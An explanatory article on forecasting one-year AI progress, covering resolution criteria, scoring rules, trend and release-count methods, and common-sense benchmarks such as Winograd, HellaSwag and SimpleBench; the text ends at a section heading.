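# Forecasting one-year gains in AI skill categories such as common sense, hallucination and embodiment

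## What a one-year forecast about an AI skill says

A one-year forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do about twelve months later. Researchers, forecasting websites, commentators and the heads of AI companies publish such forecasts, many of them around the turn of the year. Some forecasts give a score on a particular test, while others concern a skill category, a broad ability described in ordinary words that no single test fully measures. Examples include common sense and embodiment (an AI system's ability to perceive and act in the physical world through a robot body). Forecasters also treat hallucination as a category, although it is a failing. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, presents as fact, so a gain means fewer of them.

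The question "Will AI make significant gains on hallucination next year?" is easy to understand, but its answer can't be scored because it doesn't specify which systems count, how to count their false statements, how big a drop is significant or who decides. Anyone betting on such a forecast would have to settle these terms first. Forecasts of this kind are still common. Fortune (2024) reported that Habib, a former Google researcher, said "Within a year" when the discussion turned to how long a solution would take. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", and Nieman Lab describes a bet that AI experts later discussed.

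On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, users trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. In November 2025, the market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* stood at 8%. Its creator promised to judge whether the problem "has been fixed or still exists", and traders spent much of the discussion asking what that meant. They asked whether a language model with extra fact-checking software would still count as a language model, and whose word would settle the question. When a 95% reduction came up as a possible test, one user asked whether it would be measured against OpenAI's GPT-4 at its release, the older GPT-3.5, or whichever model came just before.

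### Four choices

Four choices make the question scorable: an indicator, a baseline, a threshold, and a deadline with a named judge.

The indicator is a benchmark score or real-world count that stands for the skill category. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of marking, which testers give to many systems in order to compare them. For hallucination a forecaster might pick AA-Omniscience, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. It consists of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. The models work without web search or other tools, under an instruction to answer only when confident, and a separate grading model sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). From these counts Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, compute three measures:

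- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is 0 when there are as many right answers as wrong ones. A forecaster has to name both the benchmark and the measure, because the three measures can move in different directions.

The baseline is the best known value of the indicator on the day of the forecast. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the forecast predicts a large gain or none. In November 2025, the baseline for the Omniscience Index was 4.8, the score of Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus.

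The threshold is the value that counts as a yes. Setting it takes some knowledge of the measure. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 on the index and placed fourth among 36, so a model could meet a threshold near zero without answering anything. A threshold can also be a ratio. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the State of AI Report, a yearly industry review, includes the forecast that an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) halves its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work. The ratio is exact, but the one-sentence forecast specifies neither the tasks nor the starting rate, so the graders will have to supply both.

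A forecast needs a named judge as well as a deadline because published scores can change. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed several benchmark scores for its model GPT-6 Astra after first posting them on 3 September 2026. An independent tester's figures can be inconsistent too. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch announcement for the benchmark, gives Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. If the forecast's threshold were 27%, the result would depend on which figure the judge read.

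The four choices make up a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. In November 2025 someone could have put the opening question like this: "Will the highest Omniscience Index on Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, now 4.8, reach 25 by 30 September 2026?" The threshold of 25 is arbitrary, but that does no harm as long as nobody changes it later. The answer was yes, since GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026 with 44.

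A slightly later deadline would have caused a problem, because in October 2026 the firm released version 1.1, which removed saturated questions. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its maximum that it no longer separates good systems from better ones, and questions that every strong model gets right add nothing to the comparison. Most models score lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) attributes to the change of questions rather than any decline in the models. If a forecast omits the version number, its judge has two different sets of scores to choose from.

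The harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and number of attempts during a test, can matter even more. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, singled out the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 99.9% on a harness with memory-management features designed by OpenAI, and 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness. A forecast of "80% on ARC-AGI-3" would have been right or wrong depending on which score was used. Testers also need a rule for refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines some science questions, and an evaluator can either pass these to an older model or mark them as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the score was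 93.18% under the first rule and 55.56% under the second.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts the general point as an equation. In words:

observed score = h(underlying ability; prompting method, computing budget, judge) + error

The function h depends on the benchmark and its version. Costa uses the equation to list the things that can change a score while the ability stays the same; he does not fit it to data. In his preprint, he asks forecasters to state all of these things, along with a scoring rule set in advance. A survey question has little room for so much detail, but its author can get most of the benefit with little effort by naming one public leaderboard and accepting its protocol.

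### Improved, human-level, solved

Even with a good indicator, people interpret the same forecast differently. Some take it to mean that new systems will be measurably better at the skill than old ones, others that they will match people, and others that the skill will be "solved", meaning that failures will be too rare to matter.

On GPQA Diamond, a model can improve a lot in a year without matching human experts or solving the benchmark. Artificial Analysis lists scores of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Suppose the best model rises from 40% to 55% in a year. That is a large improvement, but the model is still ten points below the experts and gets 45% of the questions wrong, so the benchmark isn't solved. The model had already passed the non-experts before the year began, so a forecast of "human-level" performance is unclear unless the forecaster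 specifies which humans.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a real example for hallucination. It compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 75% of the questions wrong, compared with 26% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model made fewer errors because it declined to answer 52% of the questions, up from 1%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 24% to 22%. OpenAI acknowledges that hallucinations "still occur" in GPT-5. Hallucination therefore improved as measured by the rate of wrong answers, but it was not solved. The comparison includes no human participants, so it can't show whether the newer model reached human level.

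The Manifold traders switched between all three. One would have counted hallucination as fixed once models made fewer things up than a person with access to Google. The market's creator used a much stricter test, under which a single prompt that produced a hallucination would be enough for a No. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems* is more precise. It counts invented citations but not ordinary mistakes, defines "regularly" as often enough that "it matters", and gives good benchmarks, if there are any, priority over the research community's opinion. The judge still has a good deal of discretion under these rules.

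Two questions on Metaculus, a website that scores members' probability forecasts for accuracy, show the difference between a modest claim and a strong one. Both opened on 12 June 2023 and used GPT-4 as the baseline. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (2023) resolved at 13 May 2024, so the improvement came within a year. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023), with a deadline of 30 June 2025, resolved No. These results could be cited both for and against a forecast of "big progress on factual errors".

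### Scoring a probability

Most careful forecasters answer a question with a probability. The Brier score measures their error as the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

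Squaring the error removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is as bad as always reporting 50%.

A forecast's score also depends on when the forecast is read. On the question about five times fewer hallucinations, the Metaculus community forecast was 80% in December 2024, about half a year before the deadline, and 10% at the end. The answer was No, so the squared error was 0.64 for the earlier forecast and 0.01 for the last one. A site that reports only the last forecast makes its members look far more accurate than they were months before the deadline.

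Forecasts are well calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. One question, or even ten, cannot show this. Over ten independent events with a true chance of 70%, luck typically moves the share that happen by about 14 percentage points in either direction. It takes about 84 events before a result of 70% lies two standard errors above 60%, and few people make that many forecasts about AI skills in a year. Brier scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare, since one set may be easier. They are more useful for ranking forecasters who answered the same questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used them that way on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the leading language models seemed to beat the human crowd but did clearly worse than a group of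 experts.

When the answer is a date or a score, forecasters usually give a median and an interval. The median is the value they think equally likely to prove too high or too low. For the date of the improvement on GPT-4's accuracy, the Metaculus community's median was 16 November 2024, and its interval, which held the middle half of the probability, ran from 7 July 2024 to 15 April 2025. The actual date was 13 May 2024, 55 days before the interval began. This miss alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because an interval of this type should miss half the time, a quarter of the time on each side. Checking such intervals requires many questions, to see how often the outcome lands inside and whether the misses fall mostly on one side. Width also matters, because an interval from next month to the end of the century will nearly always contain the outcome but is too wide to be useful.

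### Why the indicator has to come first

Suppose a skill category has five independent benchmarks, each with a 40% chance of a large jump in the coming year. The chance that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and the chance that at least one does not is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Someone who picks the benchmark at the end of the year can therefore nearly always find one that supports an optimistic forecast, or one that supports a sceptical forecast.

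Real benchmarks are not independent, because a strong new model tends to raise scores on several at once. If all five were perfectly correlated, the optimist's chance would fall back to 40%. The true chance is somewhere between that and the figure for independent benchmarks. Being free to choose a benchmark afterwards helps the optimist most when the benchmarks in a category are least correlated.

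Even on a single benchmark, a writer could truthfully report the same release as progress, decline or stagnation. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 67.2%, the highest to that date, against 65.4% for Fable 5. The hallucination rate worsened from 63.6% to 72.6% because the new model attempted more of the questions it could not answer. The index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, stayed at 43.4. Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the remaining 32.8%, or 23.8% of all questions, and 67.2 − 23.8 = 43.4. The same calculation for Fable 5 is 65.4 − 22.0 = 43.4.

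### Who makes these forecasts

Researchers often work from a trend line through past scores. They risk their standing among colleagues and sometimes the case for funding their own line of work. Superforecasters, people whose forecasts were unusually accurate in past tournaments, have good reason to insist on clear criteria because they have that record to protect. Traders on prediction markets lose money, or play money on Manifold, when they are wrong. According to Metaculus, it pools its members' entries into a median weighted by time, so one member's bravado has little effect on the published figure.

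Commentators depend on attention, and startling claims attract more of it than hedged ones. Company heads forecast the quality of products they sell, and they can leave out the date. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, in a post cited by Fortune (2023), wrote that models could learn "over time" to tell fact from fiction, a forecast that can't be proved wrong in any particular year. Sceptics also have positions to defend. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender said the problem was unfixable.

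These incentives affect which forecasts reach the public. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor reviewed a sample of claims about 2025 and found that most had overestimated progress, though she noted that people who expect little to happen seldom make notable short-term predictions. The State of AI Report (2026) grades its own yearly predictions and counts 33 full hits in 69 attempts, but such grades are open to dispute when the predictions are loosely worded. Two of Taylor's verdicts show how much the wording matters. One commentator had forecast a score of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and Taylor marked this false because the best score was 37.2%. Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor marked this "mostly false" and added that the uneven abilities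 of current systems made it hard to evaluate.

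## How benchmark trends and release dates become a probability

After fixing an indicator, a baseline, a threshold and a deadline, a forecaster can base the probability partly on how fast past scores have risen and how many new models developers are likely to release before the deadline. Respondents to the 2025 and 2026 surveys, which asked about named benchmarks, could start from the same evidence.

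In this invented example, the best score on a benchmark was 25% a year ago and is 40% today. The question is whether any model will score above 50% within the next twelve months.

### From two scores to a probability

The first step is to convert each score into odds by dividing the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones. A year ago the odds were 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Today they are 0.40/0.60 = 2/3, so they have doubled. If they double again, they will reach 4/3, which is a score of 4/7, or about 57%.

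That is above the threshold, but the extrapolation could be wrong, so the forecaster needs to estimate its likely error. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are convenient because each doubling of the odds adds the same amount, ln 2 ≈ 0.69. On this scale the two past scores are −1.10 and −0.41, the forecast is 0.29, and the 50% threshold is 0. Suppose the forecast's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold is then 0.29/0.5 ≈ 0.58 standard deviations below the forecast. About 72% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the forecaster gives a 72% probability that the score will exceed the threshold.

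This figure depends heavily on the assumed error, and also on the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.25 the probability would be 88%, and with 1.0 it would be 61%. With the original standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of passing 60% is about 41%, and the chance of passing 70% is about 13%.

A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the forecaster can't estimate the size of the error from two scores and has to use the errors of earlier year-ahead extrapolations on similar benchmarks. The method adds last year's gain to today's value, so an error in the latest score counts twice. If today's log-odds are 0.1 too high, the forecast will be 0.2 too high.

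### Why a straight line on percentages fails

A simpler method would add another 15 percentage points and predict 55%. The two methods give almost the same answer here, in the middle of the range, but diverge towards the ends.

| Time | Adding 15 points a year | Doubling the odds each year |
|---|---|---|
| Three years ago | −5% | 8% |
| Two years ago | 10% | 14% |
| One year ago | 25% | 25% |
| Today | 40% | 40% |
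| In one year | 55% | 57% |
| In three years | 85% | 84% |
| In five years | 115% | 96% |

Scores can rise slowly near a benchmark's floor and ceiling, and the log-odds scale allows for this. Near the floor, most questions are far beyond current models, so a real improvement in ability may add only a point or two. Near the ceiling, only the hardest questions remain, and a model at 98% can gain at most two points.

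However, it assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can put the true ceiling below 100%, and guessing can raise the floor above 0%. If the invented benchmark offered four options per question, last year's 25% would be no better than chance, and saying that the odds had doubled since then would make no sense.

There is a little evidence on which scale works better. Costa, whose audit of forecasting data supplied the equation for observed scores, compared six models that had taken both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. He fitted the line

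g(new score) = α + β × g(old score)

where g is the chosen scale. If β equals 1, the new test moves every model by the same amount on that scale. On raw percentages β was 1.31, so a 10-point difference on the old test corresponded to about 13 points on the new one. On log-odds it was 0.98. With only six models the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 1.16, and MMLU-Pro also changed the questions and the number of options. This is weak support for log-odds, and Costa does not claim that they are the only correct scale.

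### Counting the releases

A benchmark record rises in jumps, when a developer brings out a better model. A forecaster can therefore work from the release cadence, which is how often developers bring out new leading models. Suppose she expects three major releases in the coming year and gives each a 30% chance of scoring above 50%. The expected number of successes is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. If releases arrive at random at a steady average rate and succeed independently of one another, the number of successes follows a Poisson distribution, for which the chance of none is e^(−0.9), about 41%. The chance of at least one is

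1 − e^(−0.9) ≈ 59%.

With exactly three releases, the probability would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The Poisson figure is lower because the number of releases is uncertain, with a 5% chance of none.

Independence is the weakest assumption. Leading developers use similar training methods, so a benchmark that defeats one new model will probably defeat the next. Suppose it is equally likely that current methods suit the benchmark, giving each release a 50% chance, or that they don't, giving each a 10% chance. The average is still 30%, but the chance of at least one success falls to

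½(1 − e^(−1.5)) + ½(1 − e^(−0.3)) ≈ 52%.

If all the releases succeeded or failed together, it would be only 29%.

The trend method gave 72% for the same question and the release method gave 59%. These estimates are not independent evidence, because earlier releases produced the trend. Their average, about 66%, is a reasonable compromise.

Extending the deadline by a month raises the expected number of successes from 0.9 to 0.975 and the probability only from 59% to 62%, but it would change the result from No to Yes if a strong model came out two weeks after the original deadline. The forecaster must also decide which date counts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gives 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's model o3 and 16 April 2025 as its release date. A question with a deadline at the end of 2024 could have either counted or excluded o3 unless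 it specified which date to use.

### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that the series can continue after individual benchmarks saturate. The usual way to join tests of unequal difficulty comes from exam design:

log-odds of a score = a × (ability − difficulty)

where a measures how sharply the test separates strong from weak candidates. Under this model, steady growth in ability produces steady growth in log-odds on every benchmark, which is the pattern the invented example assumed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, found that estimated ability rose in a straight line over time, although their method used no information about dates or computing power. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model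 a score. On the index's scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for even four months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a count by Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee showing that the lead changed hands 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates the count to early July 2026.

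That is roughly seven changes a year. If this rate had always applied, a year without any changes would have had a probability of about e^(−7), or one in a thousand, yet GPT-4 had such a year. The rate had changed, and anyone who estimated it from 2023 would have expected far too few changes in later years.

Most changes of lead are also small. Data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026 list 13 record-setting models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The median step between them was about two points, and only two of the twelve steps exceeded three. OpenAI made ten of the 13 models, including close relatives such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Because these were far from independent attempts, a forecaster can't estimate the chance of a large gain just by putting seven releases a year into the Poisson formula.

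The index also shows how easily a result near the deadline can change. Suppose someone had forecast a score of 155 by the end of 2025. At the end of November the record was 153.06. On 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 155.07 in the September 2026 data, making the forecast correct. But the model scores 154.72 in the table that accompanies Epoch's July finding about GPT-4, which would make the forecast wrong. Epoch keeps adding benchmarks to the index, including seven in early July 2026, and each addition can change the scores of models already on it.

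### A published trend forecast

Epoch separates reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, from earlier ones, and fits a straight line to the record-setters in each group. The line rises 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Epoch extends the reasoning line to 1 January 2027, where it reaches 169.95, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.23 to 176.37.

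To obtain the interval, Epoch re-estimates the index 500 times from resampled data, fits a line to each version and averages the resulting distributions:

F(x | t) = (1/500) × Σ F_ν((x − a_d − b_d t) / s_d)

F(x | t) is the probability that a record-setting model released at time t scores x or less. For resample d, a_d is the line's intercept, b_d is its slope and s_d is the typical distance of models from the line. F_ν is the Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve to allow for the small number of models. The formula gives a probability for any threshold, and the chance is near even for a threshold of 170 because it is close to the centre of the forecast.

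This forecast is for a model that sets a record on the given date, not for the best score standing on that date. By 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5's record of 162.48 had stood for twelve weeks, while the trend line had climbed to about 165. A pause that long is not unusual. The record changed 17 times in 28 months, and at that rate the probability of such a pause is nearly one in five. But the answer to a survey question about "the best score on 1 January" needs to allow for it.

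A change in the trend's slope would cause a larger forecast error. Epoch AI earlier split the data at April 2024 and found growth of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it. Extending the older line for non-reasoning models to September 2025 gives about 139, but the record by then was GPT-5's 150. Epoch's interval covers the scatter around the line and uncertainty about its slope, but not the possibility that the slope will change. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of another change in pace has to widen the interval by hand.

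### Seven forecasting methods compared

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, compared seven extrapolation methods, but on a different kind of change, in which the models stay fixed while the questions become newer. Their starting point is that web text changes over time. They trained small language models on text from single years and found that performance got worse as the gap between training and test years grew, especially when the test text was the more recent.

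They then tested 13 open models from four families, plus second versions of six of them with step-by-step reasoning switched on, for a total of 19. The 12 datasets had dates between 1999 and 2025 and covered tasks such as answering questions about news, classifying patents and rating software vulnerabilities. The smallest had 4,067 examples and the largest about two million. For each period, a forecasting method used a model's scores on earlier questions to predict its score on the next period's questions.

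The table shows the average absolute error in points on a 100-point scale. The last column comes from a separate test of 28 models on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems labeled with their release dates.

| Method | What it predicts | Yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | The average of all earlier scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
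| Linear trend | The next point on a straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped Holt | The recent level plus a fading trend | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA | A value calculated from recent scores and recent errors | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Exponential smoothing | An average that gives recent scores more weight | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Last value | The latest score again | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | The output of a neural network trained on many time series | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

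Repeating the last value reduced the yearly error by 35% compared with the historical mean, and the monthly error by 20%. It also clearly beat the straight-line forecast at yearly resolution. Chronos-2 beat the last value by only 0.06 points, and did slightly worse than it on LiveCodeBench. Methods that smooth out noise did better in the monthly results on the 12 datasets, because one month's score can be unusually high or low by chance.

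Relying on old scores can even lead to picking the wrong model. On one dataset, where models assign scientific papers to subject categories, forecasts based on the historical mean had a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 as the likely best performer in all 11 years, but a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 was the best in ten of them.

These results are only indirect evidence for a forecast about next year's best AI system. The models in the experiment don't improve, whereas a year-ahead forecast is mostly about models that don't exist yet. Applied to a record score, the last-value method predicts no progress, so it can only err on the low side. It is still a useful minimum standard, because a trend method that can't beat it on past data deserves little trust. The yearly comparison also required at least five consecutive years of earlier scores, and few benchmarks of current interest are that old. The largest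 model had 70 billion parameters, and the only closed models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, were run on just two of the 12 tests. Their scores on newer questions fell in one test and rose in the other.

The advice to use recent scores does apply here. On LiveCodeBench, after Thomas and colleagues grouped related models, the average error was 8.2 points with scores one month old and 18.7 points with scores a year old. A forecaster writing in December can avoid some error by using a more recent baseline than one from the previous winter.

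### When the test changes

Trend lines also assume that the scores come from the same test. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model's success rate falls to half. METR later revised its tests from version 1.0 to version 1.1, and Costa compared seven models with results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390.

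With a slope of 1.206, fourfold growth in horizons over a year on version 1.0 would appear as 4^1.206, or about 5.3-fold, growth on version 1.1. The ends of the slope's interval give 4.1-fold and 6.9-fold growth. A forecast that combined the old version's growth rate with the new version's baseline would therefore be too low, even if progress continued as before.

Costa's audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of its 71 quantitative events, mostly benchmark results, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. These measurements share tasks and methods, so one flaw could affect them all. Costa measures the concentration by summing the squares of each source's share, which gives 0.542. The inverse, 1.85, is the number of equally large sources that would produce the same concentration. More METR results would make a fitted trend look more certain without providing an independent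 check on it. Forecasts that link training compute to time horizons have even less data, because only seven of the 62 systems have figures for both.

The 73.2% applies only to the systems Costa selected for an analysis of computing power and capability, and a different selection would give a different share. The comparison of METR's two versions includes few models. Costa calculates that it could reliably detect only a departure of about 25% or more from a slope of 1, and that detecting a 10% departure would take around 31 models. He also treats the scores on the old version as free of error, though they do contain error.

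### ARC-AGI-3

Extrapolation failed badly on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of interactive puzzle environments that produced two scores for GPT-6 Astra. An AI agent enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. Humans solve all the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), in its April revision, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models at the March launch, 0.50%. Newer models scored no higher that spring. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

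A line through these scores is flat or falling. In July, however, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for that model, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. Expressed as odds, the scores had risen from about 1:200 to 1.7:1 in about six months, which is more than eight doublings. Even a forecaster who expected the odds to double every month over that period would have predicted only 24%. Forecasters in the contests of 2021 to 2023 had been similarly surprised by scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

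Scores near the floor can hide progress when a task requires several skills at once. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four: exploring, modelling the environment, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions. As a rough illustration, if an agent needs all four and each succeeds independently with probability q, its overall success rate is q⁴. Raising q from 27% to 89% would raise that rate from about 0.5% to 63%, but halfway through the rise, at q = 58%, the agent would succeed only 11% of the time. Measuring the four skills separately would give more warning than the total score.

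The choice of harness made prediction even harder. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter, on which Astra reached 99.9%, preserves the model's reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Measured in log-odds, the gap between Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, is larger than the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. Log-odds exaggerate this difference somewhat, because a few failures change the odds greatly when scores are near 100%, but the gap is also large in percentage points, at 37.

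OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher with similar settings. Many reports in September still compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this mistake, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison.

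In May 2026, a forecaster could have estimated the chance of a score above 50% by the end of the year by counting releases instead of extending the trend. A rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k successes in n attempts. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had all failed, so counting only those three gives an estimate of 1/5 per release. With three more major releases expected, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. Including more of the failed models would lower the figure, but it would stay far above the near-zero chance that the trend implied.

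The same rule gives high chances even for benchmarks on which models have made no progress. In July 2026 Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and saw little evidence that they learned from experience. With three failed models and three expected releases, the rule would again give a 45% chance of a breakthrough. If scores on most benchmarks of this kind stay near the floor for a year, a forecaster who uses the rule on all of them will be badly overconfident. The estimate for each release should therefore also account for how often scores on earlier benchmarks rose above the floor within a year of launch.

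## Common sense

Common sense is the everyday background knowledge that people use without stating it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) describes it as a broad body of knowledge about physical objects, events, social relations, beliefs, goals, emotions and likely consequences, rather than a single skill with clear limits. It includes knowing what fits inside what, why someone would feel hurt, what caused an event and what had to happen before it. Researchers have measured it with much narrower tasks that seem to require it.

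In the best-known test item, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large," the test-taker has to decide what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, so the test-taker has to know something about putting things into containers. In another item, about time, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so he had less time to get ready for school. "He" must be Robert, or Samuel if "less" is changed to "more".

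### The tests and their scores

The trophy question comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by a word or two, and the system sees one from each pair, chosen at random. A crude rule such as "pick the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right half the time, no better than guessing. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) puts human accuracy at around 95%. The challenge's 2016 competition used 60 pronoun problems without the paired design, and the best of six systems scored 58%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance result on the original sentences was 57.1%, in 2018. The record then rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. Both of those systems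 were language models trained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on similar problems.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that the models were exploiting accidental clues. They paid crowd workers to write tens of thousands of new sentences, including the one about Robert and Samuel, and then removed the questions that gave themselves away. Their filter trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of 10,000 questions and computed for each question

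score = correct predictions / all predictions.

In each round, the filter deleted up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, provided they scored at least 0.75. These questions probably contained a statistical pattern that revealed the answer. The filtered set has 12,282 questions. People answered 94.0% correctly, and the best model answered between 59.4% and 79.1% correctly, depending on how many training examples it received.

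HellaSwag, also from 2019, asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. After "A woman sits at a piano", the right choice is that she sets her fingers on the keys. On an earlier version, SWAG, people scored 88% and the first models less than 60%, but within months Google's language model BERT passed 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) made *HellaSwag* harder by having a language model write wrong endings and repeatedly replacing those that a second model could spot. People then checked the results. Human accuracy was 95.6%, and the best model scored 47.3%.

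Other question sets cover specific parts of common sense. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes Physical IQA as 21,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday actions and the shape, material and use of objects, and Social IQA as 38,000 questions about social situations.

SimpleBench, from 2024, is a newer type of benchmark that uses trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 questions about space, time and social cues, each with six options, and the reported score is an average over five runs. The questions were chosen to be fairly easy for people but hard for models of the time.

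| Test | Year | People | Best model at launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2011 | about 95% | little better than 50% | 90.1% in November 2019 |
| SWAG | 2018 | 88% | under 60% | over 86% within months |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 95.6% | 47.3% | near human level by 2023 |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | 94.0% | 79.1% | near human level by 2021 |
| SimpleBench | 2024 | 83.7% | 41.7% | 81.9% in June 2026 |

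The date for WinoGrande is for fine-tuned systems and comes from Kocijan and colleagues, who cite work from 2021 for near-human results on all the Winograd-style sets. *WinoWhat* (2025) gives a lower score, 87.5%, for the general-purpose model GPT-4.

Models may have reached the human score on SimpleBench too. According to the introduction on SimpleBench's website, people outscore every tested model, and the best model is Claude Fable at 81.9%. But Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a web browser company, reports a leaderboard from 8 September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. Tabbit marks these figures as unverified, so 81.9% is the newest score with firm support.

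Which figure is right matters little, because the human score is imprecise. It comes from nine people who, according to Tabbit, answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 79% to 89%, which includes both 81.9% and 86.6%.

### What a trend would have predicted

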